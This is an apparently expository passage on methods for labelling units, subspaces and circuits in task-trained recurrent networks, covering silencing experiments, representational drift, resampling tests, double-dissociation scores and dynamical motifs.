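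As predicted, when irrelevant stimuli were stronger than any in training, the choices of the full ReLU and sigmoid networks began to depend on them, while those of the full tanh networks did not. Tolmachev and Engel note that strong irrelevant stimuli also affect people. In the Stroop effect, for example, people make more errors when a stimulus has a conflicting irrelevant feature. They consider this a reason to prefer ReLU or sigmoid units in models of the brain. The similarity is suggestive, but many other mechanisms could make a system sensitive to distraction.

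Sigmoid units, like rectified tanh units, range from 0 to 1, yet in the context-dependent task the sigmoid networks resembled the ReLU networks. An upper limit therefore doesn't always make a non-negative network behave like a tanh network. In the other two tasks, classifying a number and remembering one, Tolmachev and Engel report that sigmoid networks were often as different from ReLU networks as from tanh networks. The effect of an activation function seems to depend on the task.

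### Learning tasks one after another

The researchers trained most of the 20-task networks on all the tasks in random order, but a monkey usually learns one laboratory task at a time. So the researchers also trained ReLU networks on seven of the tasks in sequence, with 400,000 trials per task. They made the decision tasks easier by increasing the difference between the stimuli tenfold.

Ordinary training in sequence causes forgetting, because the weight changes for a new task overwrite what the network needs for older ones. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for changing important weights:

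$$L_{cont} = c \sum_k \Omega_k \big(\theta_k - \tilde{\theta}_k\big)^2$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the current value of weight $k$, $\tilde{\theta}_k$ is its value at the end of the previous task, and $c$ scales the penalty. The importance $\Omega_k$ is high if changes in that weight greatly reduced the error on earlier tasks. With $c = 1$, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the loss if its importance is 2, and 0.025 if its importance is 0.1. The network therefore learns new tasks mostly by changing weights that had little importance for earlier tasks.

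This protection changed the units' selectivity. In networks trained on all tasks together, the FTV distribution for the two context-dependent decision tasks had three clear peaks. With the protection, it had a strong peak in the middle and only minor ones at the ends, so most units varied to a similar degree in both tasks. Labels such as "responds to channel 1 stimuli when channel 1 is relevant" would fit far fewer units.

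The restriction on which weights could change is a more likely cause of this than the order of the tasks. Networks in which only some connections could learn had a similar central peak. Task order can't explain the result on its own, because the researchers also trained networks in sequence without protection, and the FTV distributions of those networks looked markedly different. Both sets of networks also learned the two context-dependent tasks at the same time.

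Earlier training can also determine whether a network reuses existing computations for a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on some tasks, then froze every weight except those from the rule input of a new task, MemoryAnti. If a network had already learned both to remember a direction and to respond in the opposite direction, it learned MemoryAnti quickly and reused both computations. Networks without practice in the opposite response learned the task more slowly and developed new dynamics for the stimulus period.

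#### The match with frontal eye field recordings

The 20-task study compared these results with recordings from the frontal eye field of two monkeys that had learned a context-dependent decision task. The neurons' FTV distribution was broad with a single peak, more like that of the networks with protected weights than that of the networks with three peaks. The study suggests that an adult brain may not find the best circuit for a new task because it also has to preserve old memories.

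This is plausible, but several other causes could produce a similar distribution:

- **Partial plasticity.** Networks with some fixed connections also had a single main peak, without any mechanism that protects important weights.
- **Activation function.** Gated tanh networks had a single peak even after learning all their tasks together, although it was narrower.
- **Pure selectivity.** Pure neurons that ignore the context have an FTV of 0, so they add to a central peak.
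- **Noise.** Suppose a neuron's task variances are 0.09 and 0.01, which gives an FTV of 0.8. If noise adds 0.1 to both estimates, the FTV falls to 0.27.
- **Pooled signals.** Some of the recordings combined several neurons. If an electrode picks up one neuron that varies only in the first context and another that varies equally strongly only in the second, their combined signal has an FTV of 0.

The researchers pooled the 36 stimulus conditions into four to reduce noise in the dataset. The monkeys also learned through reward, whereas the networks learned from the correct outputs. The match with the recordings shows that protected weights could produce the same result, but it doesn't show that they caused it in the monkeys. Recording the same neurons before, during and after learning would be a better test, especially if the animals learned the same tasks in different orders.

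### Labels that drift

A correct label may become wrong if the network keeps learning. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained recurrent networks with 256 softplus units on 18 of the 20 tasks, one after another. After each task, they presented the same set of trials from the first task and recorded every unit's activity.

Without protection, the networks forgot most earlier tasks. Si and Qin then used experience replay, which mixes stored trials from earlier tasks into the training on each new one. With 300 stored trials per task, accuracy on earlier tasks almost always stayed at 95% or higher. But the networks' activity kept changing even while their performance was stable, which neuroscientists call representational drift.

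Some aspects of activity drifted more than others. After 17 more tasks, the pattern of mean activity across units correlated at about 0.63 with the original pattern, but the time course of a single unit's activity during a trial correlated at only about 0.43 on average. A label such as "active late in the delay" is therefore likely to become outdated sooner than one about how active a unit is overall. The broad organisation of the trial lasted better, as population states from the same period remained relatively similar.

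The two correlations aren't perfectly comparable. The average for time courses counts every unit equally, including units that are almost silent, whereas active units have more influence on the correlation for mean activity. Neither directly measures which stimulus a unit prefers. If a unit's response to 90° became half as strong but kept the same time course, its time-course correlation would still be 1. A researcher would have to measure the unit's tuning again to know whether the label "90° unit" still applies.

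Other methods of preventing forgetting may cause less drift. In convolutional networks that learned to classify images, Si and Qin found that strongly anchoring important weights kept the activity almost unchanged but left the networks poor at learning later tasks. They then took a network with replay and added a penalty for changes in its old activity patterns. Stronger penalties reduced drift and preserved accuracy on the first task, but lowered accuracy on new ones. Keeping unit labels valid may therefore make it harder for a network to learn new tasks, although a better method might reduce this problem.

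It is unclear whether this applies to recurrent networks. Si and Qin also tried anchoring weights in recurrent networks, but the networks did not learn the sequence of tasks reliably enough for a useful comparison. The earlier experiment with protected weights succeeded in recurrent networks, with fewer and easier tasks. However, its FTV analysis compared the units' responses in two tasks, not the same unit's responses at different stages of training.

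## How to test a label by silencing units

Measuring a unit's responses can't establish what the network uses the unit for. Three units could have identical recordings, active through the memory period after a stimulus at 90° and silent after one at 270°, but silencing each could have a different effect. The first might feed its activity back into the network and sustain the memory, so silencing it would erase the memory. The second might pass the direction on to the output, so silencing it would leave the memory intact but make the response wrong. The third might receive a copy of the memory but have almost no influence on anything else, so silencing it would change almost nothing.

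### The procedure

A silencing test has four steps:

1. Write down which behaviour should fail and which should survive.
2. Silence the units and run the network on all its tasks, with no further training.
3. Do the same with random groups that have as many units and similar activity.
4. Silence a different group and look for the reverse pattern, which completes a double dissociation.

The prediction about what silencing the units will do has to be specific. If a cluster is labelled as storing the first cue, silencing it should cause errors about the first cue but not the second, and few errors when there is no delay. A prediction that performance will fall fits almost any label. Making the prediction before the test also prevents a researcher from picking out lucky results. A network with 26 clusters and 15 tasks gives 390 combinations, and some will look meaningful by chance.

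The result of a silencing test also depends on how the researcher scores the behaviour. The 20-task study counted a response as correct if it was within 36° of the target, and Driscoll and colleagues allowed 18°. If silencing shifts every response by 15°, accuracy is unchanged by either criterion, so a researcher who wants to show that a behaviour survived should also report the size of the errors. A network that fails completely and responds in random directions is still right 20% of the time by the first criterion and 10% by the second. In the context-dependent decision task, a network that has lost only the ability to use the rule may still score about 75%.

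Both studies silenced a unit by setting all its outgoing weights to zero. This has the same effect on the rest of the network as holding the unit's activity at zero.

Silencing random groups of units shows how much damage to expect from losing any units at all. If silencing a cluster of five units lowers accuracy on the anti tasks by 40 percentage points, but silencing random groups of five typically lowers it by 35, the label "anti cluster" has little support. If none of 999 random groups does as much damage as the cluster, the p-value is 0.001. The random groups should have activity similar to the cluster's, because silencing very active units usually takes more input away from the rest of the network. Matching on activity multiplied by outgoing weights is safer, because a ReLU unit with low activity and large outgoing weights can have as much influence as a very active one.

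The random groups must come from the same network, because silencing units harms some networks more than others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained 200 image classifiers with the same design on the same images. The five that did best on new images withstood silencing better than the five that did worst.

The double dissociation controls for differences in task difficulty. A damaged network may fail its hardest task first, whichever units it has lost. If silencing group 1 harms task A and spares task B, task A may simply be harder. If silencing group 2 then harms B and spares A, difficulty can't explain both results.

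In some networks, no group of units has a separate function that silencing could reveal. Every unit in Fanthomme and Monasson's standard networks mixed all the running totals, so silencing any large group should disturb every total. In their networks with a separate group for each total, silencing one group should remove only that group's total.

### Three groups in the context-dependent tasks

The 20-task networks provide a clear double dissociation. The researchers sorted the units of an example network by how their task variance was split between the two context-dependent decision tasks. Group 1 units had more than 90% of their variance in the channel 1 task, group 2 units had more than 90% in the channel 2 task, and units in a shared group had between 40% and 60% in each.

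Silencing group 1 made the network fail the context-dependent task for channel 1 but didn't affect its performance on the other decision tasks. Silencing group 2 made it fail the task for channel 2 instead. The two tasks have the same stimuli and the network was trained on them equally often, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the results.

The tasks the network could still do without group 1 also narrow the label. In one simpler task, the stimuli appear only in channel 1 and the network chooses the stronger one. Channel 1 is relevant there too, so "responds to channel 1 stimuli when channel 1 is relevant" is too broad as a claim about what the network needs the units for, though it may describe their activity well. The network needs group 1 to judge channel 1 when it must ignore channel 2. The shared group can probably handle the simpler task alone because it also receives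 channel 1 input directly.

Silencing the shared group impaired all five decision tasks. The researchers concluded that this group is critical for decisions, which is consistent with it receiving input from both other groups and strongly influencing the output. But silencing a group that merely kept the whole network in its working range would also impair all five tasks. If the label "decision group" is right, the network should still be able to respond to a single stimulus when the group is silenced and there is nothing to decide.

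Most of the network's units fell into one of these three groups. The test does not establish the roles of the others, such as a unit with 75% of its variance in one task.

### Six silencing experiments in a 15-task network

Driscoll and colleagues looked at what silencing did inside the network as well as at its performance. Their example network had 128 softplus units in 26 clusters, labelled a to z, or about five units per cluster. They describe six experiments, each with a part of a task that should suffer and a part that should not:

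| Silenced | Should suffer | Should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster c (delayed response) | Response periods of MemoryPro and MemoryAnti | Stimulus periods of the same tasks |
| Cluster f (anti stimulus) | MemoryAnti | MemoryPro |
| Cluster g (channel 1) | Comparing two successive stimuli in channel 1 | The same comparison in channel 2 |
| Cluster k (channel 2) | Comparing two successive stimuli in channel 2 | The same comparison in channel 1 |
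| Clusters t and u (category memory) | Remembering a category | Remembering a stimulus for comparison |
| Clusters a and b (continuous memory) | Remembering a stimulus for comparison | Remembering a category |

Silencing cluster c lowered performance only on tasks with a delayed response. To find out why, Driscoll and colleagues searched for the network's fixed points with and without the cluster. During the memory period of MemoryPro, the fixed points form a ring, and the network's position on the ring holds the remembered direction. The ring is at right angles to the output weights, so the memory doesn't trigger a response too early. When the fixation signal goes off, the ring normally rotates, and the position on it begins to drive the output.

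Without cluster c, the ring hardly rotated, and the network did not respond properly. In the stimulus period, the fixed points and the activity were almost the same as in the intact network, even though the units were off for the whole trial. These results fit the label "turns the memory into a response" better than "memory cluster", which a researcher might have chosen after seeing the cluster's activity vary with the remembered direction.

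Silencing cluster f likewise barely changed the fixed points or the activity in tasks that require a response towards the stimulus. Driscoll and colleagues found this separation surprising because any unit in the network can connect to any other and nothing in the training explicitly encouraged separate parts.

The last four rows of the table form two pairs, each designed as a double dissociation. But the six experiments involve only eight of the 26 clusters, and Driscoll and colleagues say that "some" clusters had such selective effects. The examples show that some clusters have a separable role, but not how common such clusters are.

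Because the borders between clusters are arbitrary, Driscoll and colleagues combined two neighbouring clusters in each of the memory experiments. This is reasonable if both have the same function. But silencing the pair would give the same result if only cluster u contributed, so the result supports a label for the pair and not for either cluster. Silencing cluster t alone, cluster u alone and then both would distinguish these cases. Researchers should also decide which clusters to combine before they see the effects, since otherwise they can keep adjusting the borders until the result looks clear.

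Driscoll and colleagues list the link between clusters and computations as a limitation of their approach. The method also depends on the activation function. In tanh networks, groups of units often have no separable role, so researchers have to silence directions in the population's activity instead.

### Single units in image classifiers

Much of the evidence on silencing single units comes from image classifiers, where it started a long dispute about selectivity. Morcos and colleagues gave each unit a selectivity index:

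$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean activity for its preferred class of images and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 8 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 0.6. The researchers then silenced units one at a time and measured how much the network's error increased.

The correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance, measured by the damage from silencing it, was only 0.095 in a small network that classified handwritten digits. In a larger network that classified photographs, it was −0.428, so silencing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Each "unit" in the larger network was a whole feature map, the output of one filter applied at every position in the image. Measuring selectivity by the mutual information between activity and class gave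 similar results, so the choice of index probably doesn't explain them.

Overall error may be the wrong thing to measure, because it can hide severe damage to a few classes. With 1,000 classes, a network's accuracy on one class can fall from 80% to 30% while its overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* found that silencing individual units did little damage on average but severely reduced accuracy on a few classes.

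The reply only partly supports the labels. According to a summary in *Selectivity considered harmful*, the class that lost accuracy was not always the one the unit preferred, and accuracy on other classes sometimes rose. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation with an absolute value of only about 0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the largest loss of accuracy for any class. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. High selectivity is therefore a reason to test a unit by silencing it, but does not by itself show that the unit is important.

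Other experiments gave conflicting results. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study in which silencing units cumulatively, instead of one by one, suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial. In language processing, one study found that silencing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than silencing less selective ones. Another silenced a "sentiment neuron" in an LSTM, a type of gated recurrent network, and found equivocal effects on performance.

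Silencing also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units, because training adjusted all the other weights to work with them. *Selectivity considered harmful*, by Leavitt and Morcos, instead adds a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises the units' average selectivity. In one image classifier, reducing selectivity improved accuracy on new images by over 2%. In another, dividing average selectivity by about 2.5 didn't change accuracy, and dividing it by about 20 lowered accuracy by only around 2%. Raising selectivity above its usual level made every network perform worse.

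Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the networks had moved their selectivity from single units to combinations of units, and found that selectivity had fallen in the combinations too.

This is good evidence that image classifiers can do without selective units. It is much weaker evidence about a particular unit in an ordinary network, which may rely on that unit even if another network would not. The results may also not apply to recurrent networks with a penalty on activity, where the clusters of selective units had separable roles.

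### How silencing can mislead

Silencing a single unit can fail to reveal its role if another unit does the same job. Suppose two units each send 1 to an output that switches on above 0.5. Silencing either unit leaves the output on, and only silencing both turns it off. A researcher who silences them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Some training methods, such as dropout, encourage this redundancy. Dropout switches off random units during training, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can withstand this by copying information to several places. Silencing whole clusters of units helps, because copies have similar activity and usually fall into the same cluster.

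Silencing a unit sets its activity to zero, which may be far outside its normal range. A softplus unit's activity never reaches zero, and it might vary only between 4.8 and 5.2 depending on the cue. Silencing that unit removes the cue signal, a difference of 0.4, but also removes a steady input of about 5 that other units may rely on. Holding the unit at its mean of 5 would remove only the cue signal.

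Fixing a unit at its mean activity is not always safer than setting it to zero. Morcos and colleagues found that using the mean did more damage in their ReLU networks, possibly because many ReLU units are silent most of the time. A unit that is at 10 for a tenth of the images and at 0 for the rest has a mean of 1, a value it never takes. A third option is to give the unit the activity it had at the same moment of a trial with a different cue. The unit then takes only values it really produces, though they may not fit with the other units' activity.

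#### Damage that spreads

Silencing a unit in a recurrent network changes the activity of the units it feeds, and they pass the change on at the next step. In the 20-task network, groups 1 and 2 strongly inhibit each other, so silencing group 1 also removes its inhibition of group 2. The network might then fail the channel 1 task because it has lost the relevant evidence, because irrelevant evidence gets through, or both. The rule input still inhibits group 2 in that task, which makes the second explanation less likely. Recording group 2 while group 1 is silent would distinguish these explanations.

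Small faults also build up over time. Suppose silencing a unit makes the network lose 1% of a remembered stimulus strength at every 20-millisecond step. Then 90% of the memory remains after 200 milliseconds but only 45% after 1,600 milliseconds, the shortest and longest delays in the 20-task study's delayed decisions. In a test that uses only the long delay, a slight weakening at each step looks like the loss of the unit that stored the memory.

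Varying the delay helps to separate the possibilities. If the network needs the unit to take in the cue, errors should appear even after a very short delay. If it needs the unit to maintain the memory, errors should grow with the delay. Silencing the unit in only one task period also helps to separate these possibilities.

#### From a group to its members

A cluster can be essential even if most of its units are not. If silencing five units abolishes a behaviour, the behaviour may depend on only one of them, or any three may be enough to produce it. For a cluster of five, a researcher can test all 31 possible subsets. A cluster of 17 units, roughly the average if all 256 units in the 20-task network belonged to its 15 clusters, has 131,071 subsets, so the researcher would have to test a random sample. Without such tests, a successful experiment supports the claim that the cluster is needed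 for anti responses, but not that any particular unit in it is.

### Redrawing the connections

A resampling test replaces every unit in the network with a new one that has similar connections, rather than removing a group of units, and checks whether the network still works. If it does, the computation depends only on what the test preserved, not on any particular unit.

In *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023) applied this test to a network that modelled an experiment with rats. On each trial a rat heard a sound, and the context determined whether its pitch or its location mattered. The network represented these two features as stimuli A and B, and its output was "left", "right" or "do nothing".

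The units were tanh units, and the recurrent weights had a simple form called rank one. The weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ is proportional to $m_i n_j$, so each unit needs only two numbers to describe all its recurrent connections. In a network of 256 units, that makes 512 numbers instead of 65,536. Four more numbers per unit give the weights from the two stimuli and the two context inputs. The test then works as follows:

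1. Divide the units into $k$ populations according to these numbers.
2. For each population, calculate the average of every number, how much it varies and how it correlates with the others.
3. Draw new units at random from normal distributions with the same statistics.
4. Run the task on the new network without training it.
5. Repeat with more populations.

With one or two populations, the redrawn networks performed poorly. With three, they did about as well as the trained one.

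#### Why one population is not enough

The theory behind the model explains this result. *Relating local connectivity and global dynamics in recurrent excitatory-inhibitory networks* describes the general class of networks, in which each population has its own connection statistics. In a large rank-one network of this kind, the strength with which a stimulus $s$ drives the network's output is

$$D_s = \sum_p g_p\,\sigma_{p,s}$$

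where $\sigma_{p,s}$ measures how well the input weights for stimulus $s$ match the recurrent weights $n$ in population $p$. This is fixed after training. The gain $g_p$ is the average slope of the activation function in that population, and the context can change it. For a tanh unit the slope is 1 when its total input is 0 but only 0.07 when its input is 2, so a strong context input makes the unit almost insensitive to anything else.

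With a single population, the ratio of $D_A$ to $D_B$ is $\sigma_A/\sigma_B$ because the gain cancels out, so the context can strengthen or weaken both stimuli together but can't select one. Suppose instead that one population passes on only stimulus A and another passes on only stimulus B. If the context sets their gains to 1 and 0.07, stimulus A has about 14 times as much effect as B, and the other context reverses this. The third population provides negative feedback, which the network needs for the "do nothing" response.

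In the trained network, units in every population responded to both stimuli, so a researcher who sorted them by stimulus selectivity would have labelled them mixed and could have missed the division of labour between populations. The populations differed in how context affected them. Before the stimulus, population A was less active in context A, where its gain was high, and population B was less active in context B.

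Barbosa and colleagues used this difference to look for the same populations in the rats. Of 130 neurons in the auditory cortex, 48 were less active before the sound in the location context, 36 were less active in the pitch context and 46 showed no significant difference. They then measured how much better each group separated "go" from "no-go" sounds in its own context than in the other. This effect was unusually strong in both context groups compared with randomly relabelled neurons (p = 0.03 and p = 0.004), but not in the third group. They found no robust effect when they repeated the analysis on prefrontal neurons. Nobody silenced these groups, so the match with the model is correlational.

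#### What resampling can and cannot establish

A successful redraw is strong evidence against labels that depend on a unit's exact connections, because the new units have different weights and therefore different responses, yet the network still does the task. "Belongs to the population that passes on stimulus A" can still be a good label, because it refers to what the redraw preserved.

A failed redraw is harder to interpret. The test assumes that the weights within a population follow a normal distribution. If the true distribution is continuous but has a complicated shape, one normal distribution may describe it badly and three may approximate it well, even though the units don't fall into three distinct types. The test also depends on the rank-one form, because an ordinary trained network has no such short description of each unit's connections.

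The redrawn networks are also variations on a single solution. Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, note that conventional training produces one network from a vast space of networks that can do the task. Three populations may be the minimum for the solution that one training run found, but another run might find a solution that divides the work differently. To learn whether a label applies beyond one network, a researcher has to train new networks from different starting weights and repeat the test on each.

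## How to label directions and circuits instead of units

A label can describe a combination of units even when it describes none of them individually. Suppose one unit carries a motion signal plus a colour signal, and another carries the motion signal minus the colour signal. Neither is a "motion unit", but their average is the motion signal. This average is a direction in the space of population activity, and a set of such directions spans a subspace. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* distinguishes the geometry of population activity, which a rotation leaves unchanged, from groupings of units, which a rotation can destroy. Labels for directions describe the geometry, so they can still be used in tanh networks, where there is no reason to expect individual units to correspond to tasks.

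### Three levels of separation

Saha and colleagues look for two subspaces, one that the network needs for task A and one that it needs for task B. They multiply the activity of the hidden units, $h$, by a square matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three parts:

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{res}\,]$$

The first part is for task A, the second is for task B, and the residual holds everything else. There are three versions of the search, each of which gives $Q$ more freedom than the last:

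1. **Reordering.** $Q$ can only change the order of the units, so each subspace is a group of units.
2. **Rotation.** $Q$ can turn the axes but has to preserve distances and angles.
3. **Bounded invertible map.** $Q$ can also stretch and shear the space. It must be reversible, and there is a limit on its condition number, which is its largest stretch divided by its smallest.

The third level can succeed where the second fails when two signals move activity along directions that aren't at right angles. For example, motion might move the activity of two units along (1, 0) and colour might move it along (0.8, 0.6). No rotation can give each signal its own axis, and removing all activity along the motion direction cuts the colour signal to 60% of its strength. An invertible map with a condition number of 3 gives each signal its own coordinate, so a researcher can remove motion without changing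 the colour signal.

To find $Q$, Saha and colleagues train it together with two linear readouts, $f_A$ and $f_B$, while the recurrent network stays fixed. The quantity to minimise is

$$L = L_{task}\big(f_A(z_A), y_A\big) + L_{task}\big(f_B(z_B), y_B\big) + \lambda L_{reg}$$

where $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the correct outputs and the last term keeps $Q$ within the rules for its level. Each subspace must therefore contain enough information to do its own task. Nothing in this formula stops $z_A$ from also containing what task B needs, so the selectivity of the damage is a separate question, which requires silencing.

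At every time step, Saha and colleagues convert the activity into the new coordinates, set $z_A$ or $z_B$ to zero, convert back with $Q^{-1}$ and let the network continue. If $Q$ only reorders units, this is the same as silencing a group of units.

### Scoring a double dissociation

The double-dissociation index summarises the results of silencing both subspaces:

$$DDI = \max\Big(\min(\Delta_1^{sel}, \Delta_2^{sel}) - \max(\Delta_1^{col}, \Delta_2^{col}),\; 0\Big)$$

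The selective drop, $\Delta^{sel}$, is how far a task's accuracy falls when its own subspace is silenced. The collateral drop, $\Delta^{col}$, is how far the other task's accuracy falls when that same subspace is silenced. The index is the smaller selective drop minus the larger collateral drop, so a single large effect can't produce a high score. If the selective drops are 0.6 and 0.5 and the collateral drops are 0.1 and 0.05, the index is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. An index of zero can mean either that silencing did nothing or that it damaged both tasks.

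Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 softplus or tanh units on 11 of the 20 tasks, reaching over 95% accuracy on each. They then compared two tasks with little in common. In Anti, the network responds in the direction opposite the stimulus, and in DM1 it chooses the stronger of two stimuli in channel 1.

| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units, assigned by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
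| Bounded invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, silencing groups of units was enough to produce a strong double dissociation. In the tanh network, 30% of units had an FTV above 0.5 or below −0.5, but silencing them did too much damage outside the targeted task. Searching for a better assignment of units raised the index only to 0.08. Directions gave a much clearer separation, as Driscoll and colleagues had predicted for tanh networks.

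The index can't easily reach 1 in these tasks, because random responses still score 20% under the 36° criterion. With a starting score of 95%, a perfect dissociation of this kind would give an index of about 0.75. The softplus network is close to that value, and the tanh network is more than halfway to it. The softplus score is slightly lower for the invertible map than for rotation, even though every rotation is an invertible map, probably because the search doesn't always find the best solution.

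Saha and colleagues also applied the method to image and language models. In the image model Swin-Base, they separated an image's content from its artistic style. An image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the content subspace did with an invertible map, but only 1.1 times as often with reordering. They did not silence any part of the model, so these experiments show that its activity contains separable information about content and style, but do not show a double dissociation. The method largely failed on the ResNets, another family of image models.

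### Could the map create the separation it finds?

For 256 units, $Q$ contains 65,536 adjustable numbers. A map this flexible might separate two tasks in almost any network, in which case the double dissociation would be due more to the map than to the network.

Most of the evidence on this comes from ten tanh networks that Saha and colleagues trained on the context-dependent decision between motion and colour. Reordering and rotation gave an index near zero for every subspace size they tried, from 2 to 50 dimensions. With an invertible map and 15 dimensions per subspace, the index averaged 0.277. The network chooses between two answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy and the practical maximum is about 0.37. The effect of silencing each part was:

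| Silenced | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Residual | 72% | 72% |

Saha and colleagues then tried to produce the same separation artificially. For each network they tested 100 random maps with the same amounts of stretching as the learned one. The average index was 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps in this experiment. New maps trained on shuffled answers gave 0.010.

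The random maps are a weak control because the worry is about optimised maps. Shuffling is better because its maps are optimised in the same way. But it also breaks the link between the network's activity and the answers, so the readouts have nothing to learn. The shuffled control's failure shows that the method needs real information about motion and colour, but not that the network processes them separately.

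Pairs of tasks that share a computation provide a stronger test. DM1 requires the network to compare two stimuli, a computation it shares with its delayed version and with the context-dependent task for channel 1. For these two pairs, the highest index across all subspace sizes and condition numbers was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. The map could not separate the tasks in either pair, even though the activity contains real information about both.

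This result also weakens a simpler explanation for the separation of Anti and DM1. Each task has its own rule input, so silencing the "Anti subspace" might just remove the signal that identifies the task. But the tasks in the other pairs also have separate rule inputs, so if losing that signal were enough to separate two tasks, those pairs should probably have shown some dissociation.

As a control, Saha and colleagues tried to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category in an image model. The content determines the category, so no subspace can hold the content without also holding the category. As expected, the method failed to separate them.

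These controls rule out the simplest form of the objection, that a flexible map can separate anything, but they do not show whether learning produced the separation. Motion and colour enter the network through different inputs, so even random recurrent weights might keep them in different directions, and silencing one subspace might just cut off one input. The label "needed for motion decisions" would still be true, but it would describe the input wiring more than a learned computation. Saha and colleagues report no control with untrained recurrent weights. A natural choice would be a reservoir like the one Enel and colleagues used, where only the readout is trained.

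The reported scores may also be somewhat inflated. The 0.47 for tanh networks is the best result across all settings tested. During training, Saha and colleagues regularly estimated how selective the damage would be and kept the version of the map with the best estimate, although they measured the final scores on new trials. Neither choice could easily raise an index from zero to 0.47, but the exact number deserves less weight than the difference between the pairs of tasks.

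#### What the residual does

Silencing the residual lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on both motion and colour. Saha and colleagues conclude that the residual contains or supports information that the two tasks share or that the other subspaces duplicate. If each task's subspace has 15 dimensions, the residual has the other 226, so the network's 72% accuracy without it is perhaps surprising.

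The network therefore needs its motion subspace for motion decisions, but that subspace isn't the whole mechanism. The residual might hold a shared process that turns evidence into a choice, or it might keep the rest of the network in its working range. Dividing the residual further and silencing the parts would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Dynamical motifs

Researchers can label what activity does within a subspace, as well as which subspace it occupies. Driscoll and colleagues define a dynamical motif as a recurring pattern of dynamics that performs a particular computation, such as a ring of fixed points that stores a direction. Different combinations of units can implement the same motif, so the label applies to both tanh and softplus networks.

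To find out whether two tasks share a motif, Driscoll and colleagues move gradually from one task's inputs to the other's:

$$u(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,u_1 + \alpha\,u_2$$

They increase $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which shifts the rule input from MemoryAnti to MemoryPro, and search for the network's fixed points at each step. During the memory period, the two tasks differ only in their rule inputs. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the MemoryAnti rule input is 0.7 and the MemoryPro rule input is 0.3, a combination that never occurs in training.

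In a network trained on these two tasks, a ring of fixed points existed at every step and shifted smoothly from its position in one task to its position in the other. Driscoll and colleagues therefore treat it as a single ring that both tasks use. With the same method, they found that the memory and response periods also share a ring.

The activity reaches the ring differently in the two tasks. During the stimulus period, the network has two stable fixed points, which attract nearby activity, and an unstable one between them, which repels it. Changing the rule input moves the unstable point, so the same stimulus sends the activity to one stable point in MemoryPro and to the other in MemoryAnti. Afterwards, its position on the ring depends on the direction of the response. A 90° stimulus in MemoryPro and a 270° stimulus in MemoryAnti therefore lead to the same memory.

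This ring stores the upcoming response, which MemoryPro alone could not have revealed, so the label "stores the first cue" would be wrong.

Networks trained on 15 tasks also reused motifs across tasks. They used the same pair of stable points for both category tasks and the same ring for two of the decision tasks. This reuse doesn't seem to come from a shortage of units, because Driscoll and colleagues also found it in networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise.

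#### What interpolation cannot exclude

Some pairs of tasks had no smooth connection, such as DelayAnti, which requires a delayed response away from the stimulus, and ReactPro, which requires an immediate response towards it. Partway between their inputs, the task-relevant fixed point jumped to a distant position and its stability changed. Driscoll and colleagues treat this kind of qualitative change, called a bifurcation, as a sign that the tasks use different motifs.

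A bifurcation on one path doesn't prove that every path has one. Consider a single unit with the dynamics

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + \tanh(g\,h + u)$$

where $g$ is the strength of the unit's connection to itself. Let $g$ be 2, and let $u$ be −1 in task 1 and 1 in task 2. The only fixed point is close to −1 in the first task and close to 1 in the second. Moving $u$ in a straight line from −1 to 1, the low fixed point has reached −0.80 at $\alpha = 0.75$. At $\alpha = 0.80$ it has vanished, and the only remaining fixed point is at 0.99.

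If a second input can weaken the unit's effect on itself, we can reduce $g$ to 0.5, move $u$ from −1 to 1, and raise $g$ back to 2. There is only one fixed point throughout, and it moves smoothly. These tasks therefore share a motif when we follow this longer path, even though they have different motifs when we follow the straight one.

Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that checking every path is impractical, so interpolation can provide evidence that two tasks share a motif but can't establish that they don't. Searching more paths could also make the label less informative. If any smooth path counts, tasks with very different computations might qualify as sharing a motif.

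The method also requires choosing which fixed point to follow, since a network can have hundreds. Driscoll and colleagues usually follow the one closest to the activity at the end of the task period, assuming that this point matters to the computation. Two tasks might have similar dynamics without sharing a fixed point. Computations that produce rhythms or track a changing input may not depend on fixed points.

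### A small circuit inside a large network

Fixed points describe how activity moves but not which connections cause that movement. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (Langdon and Engel, 2025) presents a method for finding a small circuit within a network of mixed units. Tolmachev and Engel used the same kind of circuit in their comparison of activation functions.

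For the context-dependent decision task, the small circuit has eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. Its activity, $x$, follows the equations of a small ReLU network with its own inputs and recurrent weights. A matrix $Q$ turns the activity of the nodes into the activity of the units:

$$y = Qx$$

The columns of this $Q$ are at right angles and have length 1. Langdon and Engel fit $Q$ and all the circuit's weights together, so that $Qx$ matches the full network's activity and the circuit's output matches the correct output for the task.

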